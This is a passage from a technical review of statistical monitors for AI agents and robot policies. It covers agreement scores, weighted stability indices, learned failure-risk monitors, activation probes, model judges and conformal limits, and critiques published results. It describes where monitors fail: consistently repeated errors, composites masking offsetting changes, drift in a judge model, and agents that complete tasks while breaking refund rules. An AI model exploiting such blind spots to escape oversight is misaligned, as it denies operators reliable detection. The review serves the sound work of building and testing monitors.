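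Much of this relationship comes from question difficulty, since hard questions make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. Among the 132 easiest questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent tasks ranged from −0.5 to +16.5 percentage points. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between accuracy and the number of different action sequences was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and practically zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week of harder questions could therefore raise the score even if the agent had not changed.

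Changing a model's settings can have the same effect. In a smaller test on 20 questions, Mehta varied the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased Gemini's average number of action sequences from 1.0 to 2.2, but accuracy was 75% at both settings.

The more serious weakness is that an agent can be wrong in the same way every time. Tasks where the agent behaved consistently but its majority answer was wrong made up 5.5–10% of the total and accounted for 61% of Claude's errors. A monitor based on disagreement would miss these errors. If an agent's behaviour worsened because it began repeating the same mistake, its agreement score might even improve.

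Mehta also tested a rule under which the agent answers only if three runs agree. For three of the models, this raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, while the agent answered 54–62% of the questions. Gemini gained only about one percentage point. Mehta compared such unanimity rules with a split-conformal baseline, which sets the agreement threshold on 70% of the tasks and applies it to the other 30%, over 500 random splits. The two approaches had similar trade-offs between accuracy and the share of questions answered, and Mehta concludes that the agreement score works without a calibration set.

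The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. Both approaches rank questions by the same score and differ only in where they put the threshold, so their trade-offs should be similar. The purpose of calibration is to let an operator choose a false-alarm rate, which the unanimity rule does not allow. An operator would also need questions with known answers to learn that unanimous answers are right 87% of the time.

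Calibrating the score is also awkward with so few runs. With three runs per task, 1 − s(x) can only be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. If 10 or more of 99 calibration tasks score 2/3, the limit at α = 0.10 is also 2/3, and no task's score can exceed it to trigger an alarm.

The shop would also need a copy of its systems in which actions have no real effect and each run starts from the same state. Otherwise, handling a refund request three times might pay the customer three times. Mehta points out that the agreement bound requires independent runs, and that runs would not be independent if earlier ones had altered the database.

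Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, turns agreement into a conformal score with the help of human checks. The method asks a system the same question several times, for example ten, and ranks the answers by how often they occur. The nonconformity score is the rank of the acceptable answer, so it is 1 when the most common answer is right. A person checks the top answers to 50–100 questions, and the method computes

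$$\text{reliability level} = \frac{\#\{i : S_i \le 1\}}{n+1}.$$

If the top answer is right for 95 of 100 questions, the reliability level is 95/101, or 94.1%. In Mouzouni's tests, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on grade-school mathematics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 66.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the top answer will be acceptable. Like the coverage guarantee, this bound holds only on average over calibration sets. If the true rate is 95%, a check of 100 questions will produce a reliability level above 95% about 44% of the time. The method rates a whole system on single-turn questions, so it could help the shop decide whether to deploy an agent, but it does not identify which of today's runs went wrong.

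### Weighted composites and masking

Operators may want one number that covers many aspects of behaviour. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index with 12 parts, intended for systems in which several agents work together:

| Group | Weight | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
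| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; parameter values |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages per handoff; division of roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

Each part runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three parts in each group, then sums those averages using the weights shown. Rath computes it over rolling windows of 50 interactions and declares drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

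The evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows, in which systems whose index fell below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable systems. Since the simulation generated both the behaviour and the outcomes, this result depends on how Rath modelled drift and is weak evidence about real agents. The 0.75 threshold is not a conformal limit and has no known false-alarm rate. If the window moves one interaction at a time, consecutive windows share 49 of their 50 interactions, so requiring three low windows adds less protection than it seems to.

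A composite can also stay level while its parts move in opposite directions. Suppose a customer-support system begins to send everyone the same apology and a refund. Its replies become more alike, which raises response consistency, while its tool use departs from the usual pattern:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Tool use | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Coordination | 0.90 | 0.90 |
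| Behavioural boundaries | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Index | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The rise in response consistency adds 0.30 × 0.25 to the index and the fall in tool use subtracts 0.25 × 0.30, so the two cancel. No limit on the index can detect this change, however well the operator calibrates it.

Averaging can hide a change even when nothing offsets it. Each of the three tool-use parts has a weight of about 0.083. If the choice of tools went from perfectly stable to completely different and nothing else changed, an index of 0.90 would fall only to 0.82, which is still well above the threshold.

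An operator can avoid masking by giving each part its own limit. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 10%, each of 12 limits would need α = 0.10/12, which requires at least 119 calibration runs. Alternatively, the operator can put the parts on a common scale, using runs outside the calibration set, and take the largest deviation as the nonconformity score. This needs only one limit at α = 0.10 and responds to a large change in any single part, but it is less sensitive to small changes in many parts at once. Other composites need the same caution, including AgentPulse's, which appears with the live data below.

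### Failure warnings learned from past runs

Hand-chosen weights reflect someone's guess about which changes matter. Huang and colleagues instead train a model on complete agent runs labelled only as successes or failures. After each step of a new run, their monitor converts the record of the step into weighted word counts and estimates which of 16 or 32 learned event types the step belongs to. It passes the result to a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the run. The monitor then estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within the next H steps. The researchers choose H and train a separate monitor for each value.

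The alarm threshold is conformal. For each successful calibration run, Huang and colleagues take the highest risk estimate at any step,

$$S_i = \max_t r_{i,t},$$

and set the threshold just above the k-th smallest of these values, with k computed as in the standard algorithm. A successful run raises a false alarm if its risk reaches the threshold at any step, so α = 0.10 limits the share of whole runs with a false alarm, even though the monitor checks every step.

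They tested the monitor on four benchmarks with between 6,047 and 34,397 recorded runs each, using 10% of the runs for calibration and another 10% for the final test. On WebArena, a set of web browser tasks, the average false-alarm rate was 7–9% depending on H, and the monitor caught 56% of failed runs on average. On τ²-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers, it caught 93%, but the false-alarm rate was 10.8–13.1%, above the 10% target at every value of H.

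The excess on τ²-Bench is not strong evidence that the guarantee failed. The calibration and test sets each contained 718 successful runs. With sets of this size, the observed false-alarm rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the highest rate is about two standard deviations above the expected 9.9%. The rates for different values of H all come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence of a failure.

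The study also shows that valid limits can have very different detection rates. Huang and colleagues calibrated several older scores in the same way, with the same 10% target. DeepLog and LogBERT, which find anomalies in computer logs, caught between 8% and 56% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. A third method, based on principal component analysis, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but on average only 4–8% of the run remained when it raised the alarm. With the new monitor, an average of 15–39% of the run remained, counting missed failures as zero.

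A monitor that warns earlier can miss more failures. On τ²-Bench, the monitor trained to predict failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failed runs, with an average lead of 17%. The one trained to predict failure at any later point caught 88%, with an average lead of 55%.

An agent can complete its task and still break rules, however. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs from τ²-Bench against five rules, such as refunding only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card, and found that 21 (8%) broke at least one. A monitor that learns from outcomes treats these runs as normal in both training and calibration.

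The score may also rise for harmless reasons. Longer tasks give the risk estimate more chances to reach a high value, so a shift towards longer tasks could increase false alarms. Nearly all the evidence comes from conditions similar to those in training, since every test task also appeared in the training set. Huang and colleagues state that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

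### Scores from a model's internal activations

A language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each output, may show signs of failure before its actions do. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, looked for such signs in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that they trained to act in two text-based simulated worlds.

They first needed to know which steps were going well. From each step t, they let the agent complete the task N times and averaged the final rewards to get a step reward $r_t$. They computed two conformal p-values for each step. The success p-value compares $1-r_t$ with the values for known successful steps, and the failure p-value compares $r_t$ with the values for known failing steps. A step is labelled "success" if its success p-value is at least 0.1 and its failure p-value is below 0.1, and "failure" if the reverse is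 true. A step that looks typical of both groups, or of neither, gets no label.

Finally, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to predict these labels. In ScienceWorld, which sets elementary science tasks, the probes were 83–100% accurate on familiar kinds of task and 50–100% accurate on new ones, depending on the step and the layer of the model. In ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. At the tenth step of new ScienceWorld tasks, accuracy was 50% for one layer and 100% for three others, which suggests that very few labelled steps remained at that point.

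The conformal guarantee applies only to the labels. Under its assumptions, at most 10% of successful steps are labelled "failure", but a probe trained on those labels makes further errors, which the guarantee does not limit. The reported accuracy may also be higher than a live monitor would achieve, because it excludes the ambiguous steps that received no label, and a live monitor would have to score those too. To build a monitor with a known false-alarm rate, an operator would have to compute the probe's failure scores on a fresh set of successful runs and calibrate an alarm threshold on those scores.

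To do this, the shop would need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet do not usually provide. It would also have to repeat the work after every model update, because the same behaviour can produce different activations in the new version.

### When the model judge changes

The five families differ in how much human input they need and in which other models they depend on:

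| Score | Conformal calibration | Human input | Dependence on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues: composite drift | None | Rules and a reference session | None if software checks the rules |
| Mehta: agreement | Only as a comparison | None to compute the score | None |
| Mouzouni: ranked agreement | Yes | 50–100 checked answers | Possible in grouping equivalent answers |
| Rath: stability index | None | Records of accuracy and interventions | An embedding model |
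| Huang and colleagues: failure risk | Yes | Outcomes of past runs, unless software can check them | None while scoring |
| Kaur and colleagues: activation probes | Only for the training labels | None if the environment supplies rewards | The agent's own model |

An operator without labels or clear rules might ask another language model to grade each run. Such a model judge is convenient, but the available comparisons are not encouraging. Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without special training, to estimate the risk of failure in a sample of 200 partial runs. On two of the four benchmarks, its ranking of the runs was close to chance. Self-grading worked no better in Mehta's study, where the models' stated confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.48–0.55, compared with 0.65–0.74 for agreement between runs.

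Mouzouni defines a judge's bias as the difference between its average grade for an answer and the grade the answer deserves. Asking the judge more often does not reduce this bias, because a judge that overrates long answers will keep overrating them.

A stable bias in the judge is less harmful for a conformal limit. If the judge adds five points to every run, the order of the scores doesn't change, and neither do the alarms. If it favours long answers, the monitor may catch fewer bad runs, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds because the same bias affects calibration runs and new runs.

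A change in the judge after calibration breaks the guarantee. Suppose a judge grades the severity of problems in each run from 0 to 100, and the grades of normal runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The limit for α = 0.10 is then about 33. If the provider updates the judge and every grade rises by five points, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 22%, although the agent has not changed. If every grade falls by five points, the false-alarm rate drops to 4%, but harmful runs become harder to catch.

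If the same model is both agent and judge, one update can change both the agent's behaviour and the standard for grading it. The two may also share blind spots. In an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of one model worked on a task in sequence, and both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. Neither copy acted as a judge, so this result only suggests that a judge might overlook mistakes made by an agent running the same model.

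The shop can detect a change in the judge by keeping a fixed set of old runs and having the judge grade them again every week. The runs stay the same, so a lasting shift in their grades must come from the judge or its instructions. When the shop adopts a new version of the judge, it should regrade all its calibration runs and compute a new limit before it acts on more alarms. Regrading requires the full record of each run, not only its old score. The same procedure works for scores that depend on an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. One part of Rath's index depends on such a model, and the controlled experiments described below use embedding-based scores for whole systems.

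## Robot experiments: limits that hold over a whole run

An alarm at the end of a run comes too late to stop a robot arm from dropping a cup, so the monitor has to compare a score with a limit at every step. These repeated checks give even a normal run many chances to cause a false alarm. Robotics researchers have developed limits that hold over a whole run and tested them in simulators and on physical robots.

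### The run as the calibration unit

If a robot folds a towel in 50 steps and each step gets a score, the 50 scores are not exchangeable, because some orderings are far more likely than others. The score may be low while the arm approaches the towel and higher while the cloth is moving. What the robot does at one step also affects what it sees at the next, so if the cloth slips at step 20, the scores from step 21 onwards will probably be high too.

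Whole runs can still be exchangeable. If the same robot repeats the same task from starting positions chosen in the same way, the order of the runs doesn't matter. The basic proof then applies with each run treated as a single case, no matter how the steps within a run depend on one another.

An operator who pooled the steps of 99 runs, each 50 steps long, would have 4,950 scores but only 99 exchangeable cases. If each step of a normal run had a 10% chance of crossing the operator's limit, and the steps were independent, 99.5% of normal runs would cause at least one false alarm. Steps in a real run are closely related, so the share would be lower, but there would be no guarantee that it stayed within 10%.

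### Two ways to cover every step

One solution gives each of the H steps its own limit and a smaller miscoverage level, α/H. Write $B_{i,t}$ for the score of run i at step t. For each t, the operator takes the scores of all n calibration runs at that step and computes their conformal quantile $\hat{q}_t$ at level α/H. The chance of several events adding up to at least one is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound, so

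$$P(\text{any false alarm}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} P(B_{n+1,t} > \hat{q}_t) \le H \cdot \frac{\alpha}{H} = \alpha.$$

The alternative is to reduce each run to one number, its largest scaled score:

$$S_i = \max_{1 \le t \le H} \frac{B_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

$\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the usual value and spread of the score at step t, which the operator estimates from runs outside the calibration set. The limit at step t is $\mu_t + \hat{q}\,\sigma_t$, where $\hat{q}$ is the ordinary conformal quantile of the largest scaled scores from each of the n calibration runs. A new run crosses the limit at some step exactly when $S_{n+1} > \hat{q}$, and a normal run does so with probability at most α.

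Dividing by $\sigma_t$ keeps the limit close to the average at steps where the score varies little. Suppose the score averages 1 with a spread of 0.1 during the approach, and 5 with a spread of 2 during the fold. Without scaling, nearly all the largest deviations would come from the fold, and the limit might be 4 above the average at every step. The score could then reach 4.9 during the approach, 39 times the spread above the average, without causing an alarm. With scaling, $\hat{q}$ might be 2.3, which puts the limits at 1.23 for the approach and 9.6 for the fold.

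The union bound needs far more data to give a finite limit than the method that uses the largest scaled score. Replacing α with α/H in the earlier condition for a finite limit gives n ≥ H/α − 1 for the union bound, whereas the other method requires only n ≥ 1/α − 1.

| Steps | α | Smallest calibration set, union bound | Smallest calibration set, largest scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 499 runs | 9 runs |
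| 50 | 0.01 | 4,999 runs | 99 runs |
| 200 | 0.05 | 3,999 runs | 19 runs |

Nine runs are the bare minimum. With only nine, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The operator also needs additional runs to estimate $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$.

The union bound is also too conservative when scores at different steps are correlated. If a score that rises tends to stay high, the false alarms at different steps fall in the same few runs. In the extreme case, where a run's score exceeds the limit at all 50 steps or at none, only 0.2% of normal runs cause an alarm instead of the permitted 10%. The limits are then much higher than they need to be, so the monitor misses more failures.

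### Warning before a rule is broken

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) combines conformal prediction with forecasts of the rest of a run. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "the aircraft stays at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps".

A rule's robustness value measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks it. For the altitude rule, this is the lowest altitude in the period minus 750 metres. A run whose lowest altitude is 800 metres has a robustness of 50, and one that dips to 730 metres has −20. When a rule has two parts joined by "and", its robustness is the smaller of the two parts' values.

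Partway through a run, a neural network forecasts the remaining altitudes, and the monitor computes the robustness $\hat{\rho}$ of the forecast. The nonconformity score of a calibration run is

$$S_i = \hat{\rho}_i - \rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the robustness that the run actually achieved. The score is large when the forecast was too optimistic. With probability at least 1−α, the robustness of a new run will be at least $\hat{\rho} - \hat{q}$, so the monitor gives a warning unless $\hat{\rho}$ is greater than $\hat{q}$. If the forecast has a lowest altitude of 790 metres and $\hat{q}$ is 60, the lower bound is 40 − 60 = −20. The monitor gives a warning even though the forecast itself never goes below 750 metres.

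This guarantee limits missed violations, whereas the shop's limit controls false alarms, because the calibration set here contains all kinds of run, including those that break the rule. A run that gets no warning and then breaks the rule has $\hat{\rho} > \hat{q}$ and $\rho < 0$, so its score is above $\hat{q}$, which happens in at most a share α of all runs. The guarantee does not limit false warnings. A poor forecaster's large errors raise $\hat{q}$ until almost every run gets a warning.

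The limit on missed violations is also a share of all runs, not of the runs that get no warning. If α is 0.05 and only 20% of runs get no warning, up to a quarter of those runs could break the rule.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the altitude rule in an F-16 flight simulator, with 5,680 calibration runs, 100 test runs and α = 0.05. The forecast covered the next two seconds. Its error stayed within the calibrated margin in 96 of the 100 test runs, and every run without a warning satisfied the rule.

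They also tried the union bound, with a separate margin for the altitude at each of the 200 steps. Again, no run without a warning broke the rule, but the robustness estimates were more pessimistic. However, separate margins show which part of a complicated rule is at risk of being broken, which can help when choosing a new plan.

A second test used a driving simulator in which one of two controllers steered a car through a long left turn. One rule required the car to stay near the centre of its lane, and the other allowed it to drift if it returned within five seconds and stayed near the centre for the next five. With only 200 calibration runs for each controller, the union bound could have covered at most ten steps, so Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct margin on robustness. Across the four combinations of rule and controller, the error stayed within the margin in 92 to 98 of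 100 test runs. The target was 95%, and chance alone gives such counts a standard deviation of about 2.7, so even 92 is compatible with the target. In each combination, at most two runs broke the rule without a warning.

These counts do not show how many safe runs would have set off a warning. Each test made its forecast at one fixed moment in the run. A monitor that repeated the forecast at every step would have more chances to be wrong, and would have to correct for them by using the union bound or by calibrating on each run's largest error. The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. Versions that tolerate a bounded shift are described below.

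### Several possible futures

A single interval is of little use when a run could continue in very different ways. For example, a car approaching a crossroads can safely go straight or turn left, but turning right would break the rules by taking it the wrong way down a one-way road. An interval wide enough to cover all three options contains both positive and negative robustness values, so it doesn't show that only the right turn is unsafe.

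*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate interval for each route the car might take. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network often used to generate images, produces many possible continuations from the car's current position. A classifier sorts them into left turns, right turns and straight runs. For each group, the method takes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of robustness, then corrects it using calibration runs that took the same route.

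The correction resembles calibrating complaints separately from other runs, except that nobody knows a run's group in advance, so the monitor reports all the intervals together. Among runs in which the car turns right, the right-turn interval should contain the true robustness at least 90% of the time. The guarantee does not cover how likely a right turn is.

Cairoli and colleagues compared the total width of these intervals with that of a single interval, using simulated data and a 90% target:

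| Rule | Width of single interval | Total width of separate intervals | Lowest coverage for any future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal settles at its highest level | 23.2 | 10.8 | 89.9% |
| The car does not turn right | 15.4 | 7.4 | 95.3% |
| The car keeps its distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 86.6% |
| Both car rules, plus distance from a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 92.6% |
| A moving agent avoids obstacles in a room | 1.1 | Infinite | 86.2% |

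Separate intervals were about half as wide when some futures were clearly safer than others. They were wider for the rule about distance from another car, which every test run satisfied whichever way the car went. In the room with obstacles, the agent seldom took two of its four routes, so the method had too few examples of them to give a finite interval. Coverage of 86.2% and 86.6% fell short of the target, although the paper describes coverage as always meeting it.

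### Detectors for learned robot policies

A temporal-logic rule needs measurable quantities such as altitude, so it is hard to write one that identifies a badly folded towel. Many robots now run a learned policy, a neural network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. Researchers have looked for scores that rise when such a policy begins to fail.

Christopher Agia and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, called STAC, in 2024. The robot's policy plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few, and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC typically samples 256 plans at each step and measures how far the overlapping parts disagree. It adds up the disagreement over the run and compares the total with a single conformal limit.

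In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that STAC was slow in two ways. Computing its score took 1.45 seconds per step, too long for their physical robots. Its alarms also came late, because a running total needs time to reach a constant limit. On a simulated task in which a robot places a square nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average detection time was 352 steps. A limit that varied by step cut this to 119 steps. The comparison left out a part of STAC that uses a vision-language model to check the robot's progress.

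FAIL-Detect needs no examples of failure. Its best score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce unusually large noise values, and the score is the sum of their squares. Computing the score takes about 0.04 seconds per step. FAIL-Detect uses some successful runs to estimate the score's average and scale at each step, and others to calibrate its limit by the largest scaled score.

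Xu and colleagues tested four tasks in simulation, calibrating each limit on between 70 and 693 successful runs. They also tested a physical robot with two arms on folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages are somewhat optimistic because they use the best score for each setting, chosen after seeing the results. If exactly 5% of successful runs had caused an alarm, as intended, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the detector caught 57% of failures. The average alarm came before a successful run would have ended.

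Five of the eight hardware settings had too little data for their stated guarantee. At α = 0.05, a finite limit needs at least 19 calibration runs, and these settings had only 12 to 18. With 12 runs, setting the limit at the highest score guarantees only 12/13, or 92%, coverage.

The limits worked less well when conditions changed. When the towel was crumpled or an unfamiliar colour, limits calibrated under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged runs were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. Counting them that way is reasonable if the operator cares about how the robot moves as well as whether it finishes.

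*SAFE* (2025) extends failure detection to policies that follow written instructions for many tasks. Like the activation probes of Kaur and colleagues, it computes its score from the policy's internal activations. A small network learns to estimate the likelihood of failure from successful and failed runs, labelled only by outcome. One version adds up these estimates as the run proceeds, so the score rises even in normal runs and the limit has to rise with it.

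The tests covered simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical robot arm, such as closing a door and unfolding a cloth. Each physical task had 30 successes and 30 failures. The table gives the AUROC of this cumulative version and, where *SAFE* tested it, of STAC with ten sampled plans per step. Familiar tasks are those in the new detector's training data.

| Policy and setting | New detector, familiar tasks | New detector, new tasks | STAC, familiar tasks | STAC, new tasks |
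|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.73 | 0.73 | – | – |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| π0, simulated | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| π0 reproduction, second simulator | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| π0-FAST, physical robot | 0.87 | 0.64 | – | – |

On the physical robot, the detector performed much worse when the task was new. STAC did well with one policy and no better than chance with another, so an operator cannot assume that a score that works for one agent will work for another.

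The target false-alarm rate did not reliably hold on new tasks either. *SAFE* calibrated its limits on successful runs of familiar tasks, roughly 75 to 120 of them in the first simulator, and applied them to new tasks. The false-alarm rate was close to α in two of the five settings and above it in the other three. This is unsurprising because runs of a new task are not exchangeable with runs of familiar ones. *SAFE* also used the same familiar runs to tune the detector, which breaks the exact guarantee even without a new task.

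With π0-FAST in simulation at α = 0.15, the detector flagged 40% of failures after the first step, well before a person watching the video would have intervened. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score may have reflected a difficult task or starting position rather than a mistake.

### What carries over to software agents

The arithmetic carries over unchanged, and Huang and colleagues' failure monitor already calibrates on each run's highest score, though without scaling it by step.

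Robustness values can also express rules about money or permissions. Suppose the bank in Marín and Chaudhary's example set a limit of $10,000 on the total that an agent may send to one destination in a run. With transfers of $4,800, the margin would be $5,200 after the first, $400 after the second and −$4,400 after the third. A monitor that forecast the agent's next few actions could warn of a breach while the margin was still positive.

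Scaling by step is harder to transfer to customer-support agents. Step 30 of folding a towel is much the same stage of the work in every run, so an average for step 30 makes sense. A customer-support agent may still be searching the help pages at step 30 in one run and have finished by step 4 in another. The shop could use one scale for all steps, or separate scales for different tools, but its limit would then be cruder than the one used for the robots.

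Robot researchers can also repeat one task hundreds of times in a simulator and can usually see whether it succeeded. But the shop's customers bring new requests every day, and a refund to the wrong customer can look like a success. The results on new robot tasks suggest that a limit calibrated on last month's requests may not hold for a new kind of request. Even in robotics, similar successful runs are hard to collect outside the simulator, and the towel and spill tasks had only 12 to 18 calibration runs.

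Run length can make a score look better than it is. In one of the simulators, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last for the maximum time, and a score that only counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. *SAFE* corrects for this by comparing all runs of a task over the same number of steps. Software agents that fail may also keep trying until they reach a limit on time or cost, so anyone testing a score on finished agent runs needs a similar correction.

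In these robot experiments, flagged runs continued after the alarm, so it was possible to see which alarms were false. An operator who stops an agent at every alarm never finds out whether it would have succeeded. To keep measuring its false-alarm rate, the shop would have to let a random sample of flagged runs continue, with staff approving each refund.

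## Live data: intervals around hourly agent scores

AgentPulse scores 50 AI agents every hour from public data. People already use these agents, which include Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, whereas the robot trials and recorded runs came from tests that researchers set up. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, puts conformal intervals around forecasts of these scores. Such live data would be valuable evidence, but some of the reported numbers contradict one another, and the score reflects little of how an agent behaves.

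### Four parts of one score

The composite score, written AP, is a weighted average of four parts, each of which runs from 0 to 1. The companion paper, Gao, Wang and Yu's *AgentPulse* (2026), gives the details:

| Part | Weight | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (B) | 0.35 | Average published score on up to five benchmarks, or 0.5 if the agent has none |
| Adoption (A) | 0.25 | GitHub stars, package downloads and code-editor installs, on a logarithmic scale |
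| Sentiment (S) | 0.20 | Tone of posts about the agent on public platforms |
| Ecosystem (E) | 0.20 | Number of contributors, share of reported issues closed, days since the last update, marketplace rating |

Claude Code scores 0.824 on benchmarks, 0.368 on adoption and 0.580 on sentiment. Its composite score is 0.602, which implies an ecosystem score of about 0.53.

### From a forecast to an interval

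To predict the score h hours ahead, Gao and colleagues start from its current value and move it slightly towards an average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AP}}_{t+h} = \mathrm{AP}_t + 0.003\,h\,(\overline{\mathrm{AP}} - \mathrm{AP}_t).$$

If the score is 0.60 and the average is 0.50, the forecast is 0.593 for the next day and 0.578 for three days ahead. Both forecasts are close to no change.

They use 70% of the score history for training and 30% for calibration. The nonconformity score is the absolute forecast error, so the interval is the forecast plus or minus the conformal quantile. For comparison, they compute a parametric interval, which assumes normally distributed changes and widens with the square root of h. Both aim for 80% coverage:

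| Hours ahead | Conformal coverage | Conformal width | Parametric coverage | Parametric width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.016 | 94% | 0.021 |
| 6 | 83% | 0.044 | 89% | 0.051 |
| 24 | 81% | 0.098 | 83% | 0.103 |
| 48 | 80% | 0.152 | 80% | 0.145 |
| 72 | 79% | 0.195 | 78% | 0.178 |

Conformal intervals are clearly better for short forecasts, where the parametric intervals are too wide. For forecasts of 48 hours or more, the parametric intervals are narrower and have almost the same coverage, although Gao and colleagues describe them as wider than necessary in general.

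A third method, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Its intervals covered 84% of scores at 24 hours, with a width of 0.108, but only 74% at 72 hours. This drop is the paper's best evidence for using conformal intervals over long horizons.

Gao and colleagues don't say which data produced these coverage figures. They describe a training part and a calibration part but no third part for testing. Coverage measured on the calibration errors would be close to 80% even if the intervals failed on later data, because the limit is chosen so that about 80% of those errors fall within it. The 82% and 83% at short horizons suggest that they used other data.

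### Overlapping forecasts

Gao and colleagues say that new releases of an agent violate exchangeability, but the hourly errors would not be exchangeable even if no agent ever changed.

The error of a 24-hour-ahead forecast made at noon depends on how the score changes between then and noon the next day. The error of the 1 p.m. forecast depends on 23 of the same 24 hours. If hourly changes were independent and equally variable, and the forecast were simply the current score, these two errors would have a correlation of 23/24, or about 0.96. Errors from forecasts made a day or more apart would be uncorrelated. The errors would therefore not be exchangeable, because every pair in an exchangeable sequence has the same correlation.

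The new forecast also differs from the calibration forecasts in that it overlaps with none of them, because it covers the next 24 hours and they have all ended. The calibration forecasts overlap heavily with one another, so thousands of errors may contain only as much information as a few independent ones.

AgentPulse's public data release, a snapshot from 20 April 2026, has 13,504 rows of scores for the 50 agents, or about 270 each. At one an hour, that is about 11 days of history. If the workshop paper used a history of this length, the 30% used for calibration covered a little over three days, which is room for about one separate 72-hour window per agent. Pooling the 50 agents helps less than it seems to, because a busy news day or a quiet weekend on social media affects many of them at once. Gao and colleagues did see coverage drop at weekends.

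An operator could avoid the overlap by keeping only one forecast per window. 80% coverage requires at least four windows, or 12 days at the 72-hour horizon, but with only four, the true coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Collecting 99 windows would take 297 days, during which a developer who updates the agent weekly would change it about 42 times.

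These forecasts, like others based on recent scores, can miss a gradual decline. The 24-hour interval extends 0.049 on either side of the forecast. A score that began at its average and lost 0.03 a day would stay inside the interval for five days. By then it would have lost 0.15, which is more than the gap between Claude Code and OpenAI Codex (0.464).

### What happened after a release

To handle releases, Gao and colleagues use adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a success. After a new version of the coding tool Windsurf came out, the interval widened by 35% within six hours and returned to its earlier width over the next two days. In quiet periods, it was 8% wider than the ordinary conformal interval.

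This shows that the interval responded to the release, but not that it responded by the right amount. Judging the amount would require coverage figures for the hours after many releases, but the paper describes only one release in detail and gives no coverage figure for it. It also gives weekends and holidays as examples, again without figures.

The update rule as written also has a timing problem. It adjusts the interval at hour t+1 according to whether the score at hour t+h fell inside the previous interval, but for a 24-hour forecast, that score isn't available until 23 hours after the adjustment. A live system would have to use the forecasts that had just reached their target time, so its intervals might widen later or by a different amount. If the plotted intervals follow the formula literally at any horizon above one hour, they use scores that a live system would not yet have had.

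### Stable and volatile agents

A single limit for all agents suits some of them better than others, so Gao and colleagues group the agents by the standard deviation of their average sentiment across platforms. They class the 35 agents below 0.04 as stable and the other 15 as volatile. They then calculate a separate conformal quantile for each group, as in the Mondrian method.

Coverage for the volatile agents averaged 64.6% with a single limit and 80.4% with separate limits, which also made their intervals 22% wider on average. Increases in both are plausible, since a group with larger errors needs a higher limit. Two of the 15 volatile agents still had coverage below 75%. The method allows this because it guarantees coverage for a group as a whole, not for each agent.

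The size of the gain is harder to trust, because the figures for the single limit don't fit together:

- The paper reports average coverage of 80.4% across all 50 agents. It also reports 80% for the 35 stable agents and 64.6% for the 15 volatile ones, which gives an average of 75.4%. To reach 80.4%, the stable agents would need coverage of about 87%.
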